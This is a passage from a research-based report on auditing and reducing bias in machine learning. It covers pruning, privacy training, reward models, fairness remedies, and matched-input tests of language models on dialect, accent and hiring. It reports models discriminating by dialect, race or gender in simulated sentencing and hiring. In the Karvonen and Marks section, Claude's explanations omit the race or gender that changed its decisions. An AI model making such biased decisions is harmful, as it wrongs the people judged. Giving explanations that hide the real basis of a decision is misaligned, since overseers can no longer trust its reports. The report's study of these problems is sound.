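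Testing a model on records newer than its training data can reveal, before it goes into use, whether it is becoming outdated. For example, a hospital with records from 2015 to 2024 can train on the years up to 2021 and test separately on 2022, 2023 and 2024. If errors grow each year for one group, this suggests that the model is becoming outdated for that group. Developers often test on a random share of their records instead, but that share is as old as the training data. Testing by year has two drawbacks. The newest records can't be used for training until the test is over, and one year may contain too few people from a small group to give a reliable result.

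Test sets become outdated too. Hutiri and Hoag warn that FHIBE's photos, which date from 2011 to 2024, could eventually give an outdated or stereotypical picture of people and their surroundings. A change in equipment can also make data less representative, even for the same population. Most participants in the Spanish hearing-loss study had implants from a single manufacturer, so a model trained on their results may not work for people with other implants.

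### Text and pictures from the web

Nobody can inspect every item in the datasets used to train language and image models, so auditors take samples or measure one pattern across many sources.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) examines age bias because age can be compared with official statistics. The US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. Yet in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles. The gap was widest in occupations with high pay and status. Nine language models trained on internet text also associated women with being younger than men.

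An image search for "CEO" can be accurate and still misrepresent the workforce by showing few women. Even a perfectly representative sample of the web would misrepresent it.

In an experiment with 459 Americans, searching Google for images of occupations strengthened participants' age-related gender bias, including in their hiring preferences. When the researchers had ChatGPT write and rate CVs, it presented women as younger and less experienced, and gave higher ratings to older men. This is consistent with the bias the researchers found online, but it doesn't prove that web data caused ChatGPT's behaviour, because OpenAI's later training of the model could also have contributed.

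Other audits examine which languages and countries are represented. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024, which covered 608 languages and came from organisations in 67 countries. The number of languages had risen over time, but relative coverage of languages and regions had not improved significantly since 2013. For example, a small new dataset in Yoruba can add a language to the count, but Yoruba's share stays tiny if the English datasets are much larger.

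A dataset can list a language without containing good data for it. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) had people check samples from 205 collections of text, each labelled as a particular language. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, and the problems were worst for languages with little material online. A developer who relied on the labels could believe that a model had been trained on a language when the data contained only mislabelled fragments.

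Targeted collection is the obvious response, but collecting data from the web raises questions of consent. Longpre and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the datasets they audited had restrictive licences, although more than 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. Developers who want more text in a scarce language may have to negotiate with the few publishers, broadcasters or communities that have it.

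### Accurate records of an unjust past

The cost records that Obermeyer and colleagues studied accurately showed that the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. An auditor who only looked for errors would therefore have approved the data.

Samulowitz and colleagues, cited by Arias-Duart and colleagues, found that women with pain received less effective relief and fewer opioids than men, but more antidepressants and mental health referrals. A model trained on a hospital's recent prescriptions to recommend treatment would learn to undertreat women, even if the records included the right share of women and correctly stated what every doctor prescribed.

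To notice this, an auditor needs a standard from outside the records, such as medical research or the patients' own accounts. Sometimes that standard can also supply a better label. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson et al., 2021) examines why Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. The radiologists' grades accounted for only 9% of the difference in pain. Pierson and colleagues then trained a model on the same X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, and its predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to come from something visible in the knee that the standard grades leave out. The improvement also depended on training data that included patients of different races and incomes.

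## Training experiments that change one thing at a time

A data audit alone can't separate the effects of a model's data from the effects of its design. To do that, researchers train several models, changing one aspect of either the data or the design and keeping everything else fixed. If the gap between groups changes by more than chance would explain, whatever they varied helped to cause it. Training involves random choices, such as a model's starting values, so even two models trained in the same way on the same data will have slightly different gaps. Careful researchers therefore train many copies of each version.

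### The dispute over whether bias is only a data problem

In June 2020 a picture spread on Twitter in which a tool for sharpening blurry photos had turned a blurred but recognisable Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system would make everyone look African if its developers trained it on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*, disputed this in a heated public exchange.

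In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) argues that a rule can be biased even when the data is accurate. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area sorted pupils into online classes by surname but had not hired enough teachers. The classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and most pupils whose names began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names contained no errors, but the boards could have avoided the problem by changing the rule, for instance by sorting pupils at random.

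LeCun's prediction about Senegal is plausible, but it covers only what would happen if developers kept the system and changed the data. Sara Hooker's essay *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) considers what would happen if they kept the data and changed the system. Hooker argues that choices such as how long to train a model, or whether to add privacy protection, can affect its accuracy for groups that are scarce in the data. She also points out that rebalancing data is expensive and requires developers to know in advance which traits matter and to have them recorded for everyone, so changing the design may be cheaper.

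Training data still matters. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) describes a field experiment in which about 400 engineers built models to predict people's mathematical ability. The researchers randomly gave some engineers a biased sample and others a representative one, and most of the bias in the predictions came from the biased samples. The effect of biased data can be hard to predict. According to *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019), if prejudiced managers hired only outstanding Black applicants, a model trained on the hired employees' performance could favour Black applicants.

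### Pruning and rare cases

The experiments behind Hooker's essay changed the model's design and kept the data the same. One set tested the effects of pruning. A neural network contains millions of numbers called weights, and developers often prune it by setting most of them to zero so that it runs faster or fits on a phone.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to tell whether a celebrity in a photo had blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training photos and blond men 0.85%. The team trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table shows approximate error rates before and after this pruning, calculated from the relative changes the team published. A false positive is a person wrongly classified as blond.

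| | Men, full network | Men, 95% pruned | Women, full network | Women, 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| False negative rate | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the rate rose by about 50% for men and 6% for women. But the men's increase is only half a percentage point, and the false negative rate rose more for women. Total errors rose by about a quarter for each sex. The evidence on age is clearer, because total errors rose by 36% for people not labelled young and by 21% for people labelled young.

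This probably happens because pruning keeps the weights that matter most to average performance. Weights that help only with blond men affect fewer than one photo in a hundred, so removing them barely changes the average. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) found the same pattern after controlling for network type, dataset and pruning method. Scarce or visually complex categories lost the most accuracy.

Hooker and colleagues also suggest using these errors in audits. If the pruned networks usually give one answer for a photo and the full networks another, the photo tends to be a hard or unusual case. An auditor can collect such photos even when the dataset doesn't record anyone's age or gender.

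### What later work changed

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, repeated the test on the same celebrity photos with longer training and a better pruning method. They measured bias amplification, which is how far a model exaggerates a pattern. For example, if women are 90% of the people wearing earrings but 95% of those the model labels as wearing them, the amplification is five percentage points. Pruning could remove 90 to 95% of a network's weights without substantially increasing bias, and overall accuracy improved slightly. Beyond 95%, bias rose for some traits. The damage in the 2020 experiment therefore came partly from how the team pruned and trained, which supports the argument that design matters.

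The number of traits a network learned also had a large effect, even without pruning. Networks that learned a single trait, such as whether someone has a big nose, amplified gender patterns about three times as much as networks that learned 40 traits at once. For "big nose", the amplification was 11 percentage points in the single-trait networks and 3 in the 40-trait networks.

The most recent evidence comes from speech recognition. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from OpenAI's Whisper model, which processed the sound in a larger system. Each time, they retrained the part that connects Whisper to a language model. They never used information about speakers' groups. The table shows the word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words, for the largest version of Whisper. The last two columns compare Black and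 Asian speakers.

| Layers removed (of 32) | Everyone | Asian speakers | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6 | 13.7 | 20.6 | 27.2 | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 13.1 | 20.1 | 28.1 | 15.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 16.3 | 22.7 | 34.3 | 18.0 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 22.2 | 28.4 | 42.8 | 20.6 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.7 | 51.0 | 24.5 | 1.9 |

A developer who looked only at the second column would remove two layers and think the system had improved, although it had become slightly worse for Black speakers. This small change is uncertain because the team trained each version only once, and their significance test accounts for the choice of recordings but not for variation between training runs. The larger increases further down the table are harder to attribute to chance. Even so, the ratio stays close to two throughout, and pruning roughly doubled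 the errors for both groups. Whether pruning made the system less fair depends on whether fairness is judged by the ratio or by the number of extra mistakes. For someone who relies on captions, the extra mistakes probably matter more.

Kolluri and colleagues then tried to repair the pruned systems with LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute. It reduced errors for every group, but at each level of pruning it helped Asian speakers proportionally more than Black speakers. In a separate set of English, Danish and Dutch recordings, pruning did not clearly widen the gaps between accents, so the effect does not hold for every kind of group or dataset.

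Developers also compress models by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten language models with 50 quantized versions. On some tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, but the average bias score stayed the same because the switches in each direction cancelled out. Answers the original model was uncertain about were the most likely to switch. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others, and which groups saw more or less bias varied unpredictably between model families.

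*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found less change. Gaps between groups mostly stayed the same, though generated text became less fair. Both results suggest that quantization doesn't consistently increase or reduce bias. For pruning, *Less Is More?* (2025) found that removing more of a language model could make its summaries of people's opinions less fair while their quality held up. With either method, developers have to test the compressed model on each group, because tests of the original don't show the effects of compression.

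### The cost of privacy

Hooker's other main example is differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what anyone can learn about one person from a trained model. If two datasets differ only in one person's record, the probability that training produces a model from any given set may differ between the two datasets by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. The factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and almost 3,000 when ε = 8, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

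The usual way to get this guarantee changes each step of training:

1. For each example in a small batch, the computer works out the gradient, which is the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that example.
2. It clips each gradient, meaning that it shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit.
3. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise before changing the weights.

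Clipping limits how much any one person's data can influence the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains. But a model can learn about a group with few examples only if each one has a strong influence.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, used handwritten digits to show that differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for an underrepresented class. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. A model trained without differential privacy recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With differential privacy, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

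They then tested clipping and noise separately. Each alone gave 93% accuracy on 8s, so most of the damage came from the combination. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for 8s and less than 3 for the other digits. A limit of 1 would therefore shrink a typical 8's gradient to a twelfth of its length, while a common digit's would keep at least a third. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and the noise was about as large as the correction that remained after clipping, so the network could not learn to correct its errors on 8s.

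Privacy protection also reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. It also hurt a model's performance more on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of the 61,000 tweets in the data. Scarcity didn't fully explain the effect, since a model that classified wildlife photos still did well on reptiles, a fairly small category. Showing the model rare records more often is a standard remedy for scarcity, but it can't simply be added here because the privacy guarantee depends on limiting how much each record counts.

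Later experiments confirm the effect but show that it can sometimes be avoided. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) found that differential privacy reduced overall accuracy on all six datasets they tested and widened the accuracy gap on four. Other researchers had suggested that the gap appears because developers reuse settings, such as the learning rate, that they chose for ordinary training. Choosing new settings for private training reduced the accuracy gap on three datasets but completely removed the added gap on only one, COMPAS. Trying many settings on private data also leaks some information about that data.

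Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, had better results when they took a network already trained on millions of public photos and trained it further on chest X-rays with differential privacy. Gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were no larger overall than in a network trained without differential privacy, and overall performance fell only slightly. A network that already recognises shapes and textures presumably needs to learn less from each patient's record, so limiting the record's influence does less harm. Most of the results used ε = 8, which is a loose guarantee in theory, but the team reports that the finding also held at smaller values.

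### The values in reward models

A language model's training objective can contain a judgement about what is good. To train a model on human preferences, developers usually build a reward model, which predicts people's choices and scores the language model's answers. The reward model's scores may depend on more than the people who made the choices.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model's value biases also depend on the language model it is built from. The team studied ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each one 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every possible one-word answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and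 Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same human choices, and the top answer was a form of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

The original language models already had the same leanings before any reward training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting models, using identical settings and preference data. The difference appeared again and was hard to remove with more preference data. This is strong evidence that the choice of starting model matters, but it doesn't settle the older dispute, because Llama and Gemma differ in both training data and design, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of the two.

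Reward models can also favour stereotypes about particular groups. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models on bias, safety, morality and ethical reasoning. When scoring stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of a text, the leading models tended to reject stereotypes about race and religion but prefer those about gender and occupation. Averaging these opposite tendencies gives a score near zero, which looks like neutrality. Models that ranked higher on a standard quality benchmark were better at avoiding stereotypes about race, but not those about gender.

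*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models with people's opinions on controversial topics and found that the models matched several demographic groups poorly. Instructing a model to take a particular group's view did not fix this. These two studies measure finished reward models without changing one thing at a time, so they can't show whether the cause is the people who made the choices, the starting model or something else.

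### Adding a known bias

With real data, nobody knows the right answers well enough to check whether a remedy has recovered them. Researchers can instead start with data they treat as correct, damage it in a known way, apply a remedy and compare the result with the original. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did the damaging step when they removed most of the 8s, but they did not test a fairness remedy on the resulting data.

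Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, built software for the full procedure. A user can remove members of a group, change their labels or distort their features, then see which remedies bring the model's predictions closer to the original labels. They demonstrated it on artificial data.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Michael Wick, Swetasudha Panda and Jean-Baptiste Tristan (2019) varied the amount and type of bias to test the common belief that fairness reduces accuracy. The loss of accuracy largely disappeared when they measured it against unbiased labels. As in the hiring example with prejudiced raters, a correct rule can appear inaccurate when tested against biased labels, so a company that judged remedies by its own records might reject one that worked. The researchers also found that methods that impose fairness during training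 could fail when the bias lay in who was in the training data.

Injected biases are simpler than real ones. A researcher might change 40% of one group's positive labels at random, whereas real raters may mostly overlook people from certain colleges, become stricter over the years and discourage some candidates from applying. Unless the original data is artificial, it usually has unknown biases too. These experiments are therefore better at ruling out a remedy than at proving it will work for a particular company.

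### Retraining on a model's own outputs

Another kind of experiment uses one model's outputs to train the next, as happens when developers collect text from a web that already contains AI writing. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that rare content disappears first and that later models produce an ever narrower range of outputs.

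Probability explains part of this. Suppose 2% of texts are in a minority dialect, and each new model learns only from 100 texts that the previous one wrote. Even if the first model reproduces the 2% rate perfectly, there is a 13% chance (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times) that none of its 100 texts are in the dialect. The dialect would then be missing from the training data of every later model. Real training sets are far larger, which slows loss by chance, but models can also favour common patterns and so lose rare ones faster.

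In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Sierra Wyllie, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot (2024) found that accuracy, fairness and the share of minority groups could all decline over the generations of such chains, even when the first dataset was unbiased. This resembles the urn model of policing, in which unequal patrols can arise from an equal start. The researchers reduced the harm by choosing each generation's training examples to balance groups better. Keeping the original data may also help. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models did not collapse when each generation's outputs were added to the human data instead of replacing it.

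### Remedies before, during and after training

Developers can intervene before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the data, for example by giving more weight to records from an underrepresented group or adding copies of sentences with "he" changed to "she". In-processing changes the training, for example by penalizing unequal error rates. Post-processing changes the model's outputs but not the model, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

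The largest comparison favours post-processing, the last and simplest option. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, André Cruz and Moritz Hardt (2024) evaluated thousands of models on several tabular datasets, such as census records, and looked for the best accuracy each method could achieve at each level of inequality in error rates. No method they tested did better than training the most accurate model available and then post-processing its outputs.

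Earlier studies had often reached other conclusions because they compared methods that used different underlying models. If a new fairness method uses a powerful model and the old one a weak model, the new method will look better even if its fairness step adds nothing. To remove this difference, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each model by choosing new cut-offs that ignore fairness, which showed how accurate the underlying model was. They could then apply the same post-processing to every model.

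The result is strong, but it applies to a particular task. Post-processing for equal error rates requires the developer to know each person's group when making the decision, and using race in this way may be illegal. Post-processing also equalises errors against the recorded labels, so it won't correct prejudice in those labels.

Results for images are less encouraging. In *MEDFAIR* (2023), Yongshuo Zong, Yongxin Yang and Timothy Hospedales compared eleven training methods on nine medical-imaging datasets. Methods designed to reduce bias were not significantly fairer than ordinary training. The rule for choosing which version of a model to keep mattered more. A hospital could therefore do more good by rejecting versions that perform badly for one group than by adopting a training method designed to reduce bias.

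*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cleaner text produces a less biased model. Its pre-processing system counts mentions of each group, removes sentences that contain stereotypes, and adds rewritten sentences to balance the groups. This measurably reduced bias in the data with respect to gender, religion and age. However, several language models given further training on the cleaned text did not consistently do better on tests of bias.

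Many earlier studies could not have detected this problem because they compared a model trained further on cleaned text with the same model before that training. This mixed the effect of cleaning with the effect of further training. Comparing it with a model trained further on the uncleaned text would isolate the effect of cleaning. The result may have been disappointing because the models had learned the stereotypes from far more text in pretraining, much as reward models kept the leanings of their starting models. Görge and colleagues also suspect that the bias tests are inadequate. Their experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers cleaned all of the pretraining data.

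### Equality by making one group worse off

A gap between two groups can close because one group does better or because the other does worse. Philosophers call the second case levelling down. In the speech experiment, pruning increased errors for every age group, but it narrowed the gap between them because errors rose most slowly among the oldest speakers, who had started with the most.

Remedies can have the same effect. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, Karri and Mallireddy (2025) tried two forms of pre-processing on a small set of artificial sentences about men and women in various jobs. Swapping the gendered words cut the gap between the sexes from 7.2 to 0.7 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell from 96.7% to 95.6%. If the gap is a difference in accuracy, then accuracy for the better-served sex must have fallen, from at least 96.7%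 to at most 96.3%. Having a language model write more varied sentences left a gap of 1.9 points but raised overall accuracy to 99.1%. Most people would prefer the second model, despite its larger gap.

Dominik Zietlow and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found this pattern across existing fairness methods for image classification. The methods reduced gaps between groups mainly by making the classifier perform worse for every group, with the largest decline for the group it had served best.

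Post-processing can do this deliberately. In the earlier loan table, both groups have a false negative rate of 25%, but the bank wrongly refuses 12.5% of reliable borrowers in group A and 33% in group B. If the bank has only the model's yes-or-no flags, it can equalize the rates by refusing a random quarter of group A's unflagged applicants and approving a random one in twelve of its flagged ones. Group A's false negative rate stays at 25%, and its false positive rate rises to 33%. The bank now refuses about 27 reliable borrowers in group A instead of 10, and its decisions for group B don't change.

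Some losses are unavoidable when people compete for a fixed number of places, because choosing one applicant means turning away another. But transcribing one person's speech badly or missing a disease in one patient's scan doesn't help anyone else. For tasks like these, developers should report the error rate for each group, as Kolluri and colleagues recommend, and judge a remedy partly by whether it lowers the error rate for the worst-served group.

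## Tests of language models with matched inputs

In the experiments on pruning and privacy, researchers trained the models themselves. Outsiders can't retrain most commercial language models, but they can change the inputs. In a matched-input test, researchers give a model two versions of the same material that differ only in a group signal, such as a name, dialect or accent, and compare the outputs.

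The method comes from field experiments on people. Social scientists and government agencies have used them for at least fifty years to study discrimination in areas such as hiring and housing, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models* (2024). In the best-known one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. They randomly gave each CV a name common among white Americans, such as Emily or Greg, or one common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Employers called back about one in ten of the applicants with white-sounding names and one in fifteen of the others. Real applicants also differ in schooling and experience, so comparing them would not have isolated the effect of the name. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) applied the same design to ChatGPT, using Dutch-language CVs that differed only in the candidate's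 name.

### A small example

Suppose an auditor submits 100 CVs to a model twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B.

| | Invited with B name | Rejected with B name |
|---|---|---|
| Invited with A name | 40 | 12 |
| Rejected with A name | 4 | 44 |

The model invites 52% of the CVs with an A name and 44% of the same CVs with a B name. The impact ratio is 0.85, which would pass the four-fifths test.

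Only the 16 CVs for which the decision changed are evidence about the effect of the name. Language models often give slightly different answers to the same question, so some decisions would change even if the name had no effect, but those changes should go in each direction about equally often. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so this result is suspicious but not conclusive. If the auditor tested 1,000 CVs, which is cheap with a language model, and the split was 120 to 40, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

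The auditor should also use many names for each group, because any single name may suggest an age or social class as well.

### Judging people by how they write

A person's dialect can reveal their background without anyone mentioning it. In the 1960s, sociolinguists developed the matched guise technique, in which listeners rate recordings of one speaker using different accents or languages. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique to test 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers gave each model texts in African American English and in Standard American English. One text about bad dreams included "they be feelin too real", and its counterpart included "they feel too real". They then measured how strongly the model linked each writer to various adjectives and jobs.

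Hofmann and colleagues tested five language models for associations with African American English. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked to it most strongly included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five that Americans associated with African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. When asked about African Americans directly, four of the five models gave answers more positive than any attitudes researchers had recorded in people. Training on human preferences made the answers to direct questions more favourable but left the associations with African American English in place.

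The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or psychologist. In hypothetical trials, they convicted 69% of defendants who used African American English and 62% of those who used Standard American English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 28% of the first group and 23% of the second. These figures don't predict how large the effect would be in a real court, which would have far more evidence than a short text. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the results.

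*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested which traits models associated with speakers and, in a separate task, what decisions they made about them. According to the broadcaster DW, the models stereotyped dialect speakers in nearly all tests, describing them as uneducated or in need of anger management. Telling a model that the text was in dialect made the bias worse, whereas mentioning African Americans openly had made the answers in the American tests more favourable. Perhaps developers have trained their models to be careful about race but not about regional dialects.

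Comparing only two American varieties can't show whether a model is reacting to race or to a dialect's low prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*. Both Nigerian varieties suggest a Black speaker, but Pidgin has less prestige, so a model that marked down only Pidgin would seem to be reacting to prestige. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes the test. Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in all four varieties. They measured how strongly ten models with downloadable weights linked the writer to words such as "reliable" or "shady" when judging a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. From over half a million scores, they found that the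 models could associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

In Smith's *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (2026), an interview with the two researchers, Abdullah explains that this bias is in the probabilities a model assigns to words, so ordinary tests of its finished text will miss it. For the same reason, the scores don't measure how many tenants a screening product would turn away.

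Systems can also be less useful to people who write in certain dialects. Pan, Choi and colleagues, in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, rewrote multiple-choice questions in other varieties of English and found that accuracy fell by up to 20%. In several dialects, three grammatical features accounted for most of the loss, including leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she tired". Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, found that six models were more likely to continue a text in Standard American English even when it had begun in African American English.

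It isn't always clear whether two matched inputs have the same content. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested how models rate interview answers that contain hedges, such as "I think", and answers that leave out articles such as "the", as many people learning English do. Every model penalised hedging, but only about half penalised missing articles. An employer could argue that hedging is a fair reason to give an aspiring spokesperson a lower score, but would find it harder to defend marking down a welder for leaving out "the".

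### Accents in spoken questions

Some newer models take speech directly as input, so they can respond to an accent that a written transcript would remove. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three such models in 2,880 controlled interactions covering six English accents. Another language model then compared pairs of answers given to speakers with different accents. Answers to Eastern European speakers won 31.6% of the time and lost overall to those for every other accent. Their answers gave less helpful advice but were not ruder, since 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness were ties.

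The size of the gap depended on the model. Helpfulness scores for the best-served and worst-served accents differed by 0.59 points in LFM2-Audio, but by only 0.14 in Qwen3-Omni. When the judging model picked the best and worst answers from larger groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English, so the result also depended on the method. The evidence for an accent penalty is therefore only suggestive, especially since just 18 people checked the judging model's decisions.

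*VIBE* (2026) repeated its accent tests on a second set of recordings, with different sentences and speakers of different first languages. The results were largely the same, although the second set had only 24 speakers. Models that were more biased on one set also tended to be more biased on the other (a rank correlation of 0.76). On the test's scale, accent made more difference when the models gave advice (8.25) than when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). A company that tested only its hiring assistant could therefore underestimate accent bias in its advice service.

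### Hidden associations in models that pass explicit tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024; published version 2025), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, began with GPT-4's good results on standard bias tests. The BBQ benchmark, for example, includes questions that can't be answered from the text given, and GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

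The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair groups with words. Their version asks a model to assign each word in a list to one of two groups. In one example, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "girl" or "boy". It gave "girl" seven subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" seven, five of them in science and mathematics. The bias score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts one:

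5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

A score of 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. Across 33,600 prompts, eight models showed biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The strongest associations concerned race, but they depended partly on wording. GPT-4 assigned eight positive words to "white" and eight negative words to "black", but both words also name colours, which have their own connotations. The bias was weaker, though still present, when the test used African names.

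To see whether the associations affected decisions, Bai and colleagues asked models to divide roles between two people. For example, GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive one. Across the eight models, such decisions were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes, but less strongly than the associations. In a few cases, the bias was in the opposite direction, such as a preference for gay candidates. The researchers designed these tasks to bring out hidden bias, so the results show that it can affect decisions, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

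Explicit and implicit bias can differ, so reducing one may not reduce the other. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that techniques for removing explicit bias may not affect implicit associations.

Asking a model to choose between two people can also reveal a bias that separate ratings hide. A model may give two equally good candidates 8 out of 10 each, but when it has to pick one, a slight leaning may decide the result nearly every time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a stronger dialect bias when models compared matched tweets than when they rated each one alone. In hiring, Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* reports that models more often chose CVs with female names in direct comparisons but rated men and women almost equally when scoring each CV alone. The order of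 the candidates also affected decisions, so an auditor should present each pair in both orders.

### Hiring tests that disagree

Other tests have also found a preference for women. *Auditing the Use of Language Models* took real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district and changed the details that indicated race and gender. The models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) randomly assigned names to CVs and found higher scores for women but lower scores for Black men.

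Two groups can also receive the same average score even when a model weighs their qualifications differently. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, based artificial profiles on real ones from a European freelance marketplace and tested every combination of the traits they studied. They found minimal average discrimination against minority groups, but signs of ability carried different weight in different groups. Suppose a certificate raises men's scores from 5 to 8 and women's from 6 to 7. If half of each group has the certificate, both groups average 6.5, but women with the certificate score lower than men with it.

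These tests may disagree partly because they use different signals. A name is an obvious sign of race or gender, and developers have trained models not to discriminate by either. That training might overcorrect when the signal is a name and have no effect when it is a dialect. This would fit the contrast that Hofmann and colleagues found between open and hidden attitudes, but nobody has shown that it explains the hiring results. The studies also used different models, CVs and instructions.

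*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that the details surrounding a CV can also change the outcome. Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate almost eliminated bias, and Karvonen and Marks confirmed this in a simple test with four anti-bias instructions. They then added realistic details, such as Meta's name, location and description of its culture, while keeping the same instructions. Mistral Small's bias in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no.

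Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the instructions were to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every bias that appeared in these experiments favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. Its explanations never mentioned either, so reading them would not have exposed the bias. Removing names doesn't always prevent this bias, because models also favoured otherwise anonymous candidates whose CVs mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which have mostly Black students, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory.

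Given these results, anti-bias instructions are a weak remedy on their own. A company that uses them should test the complete prompt it plans to use, including the job description and selection rule, and retest it after any change in wording.

### Editing a model's internal representations

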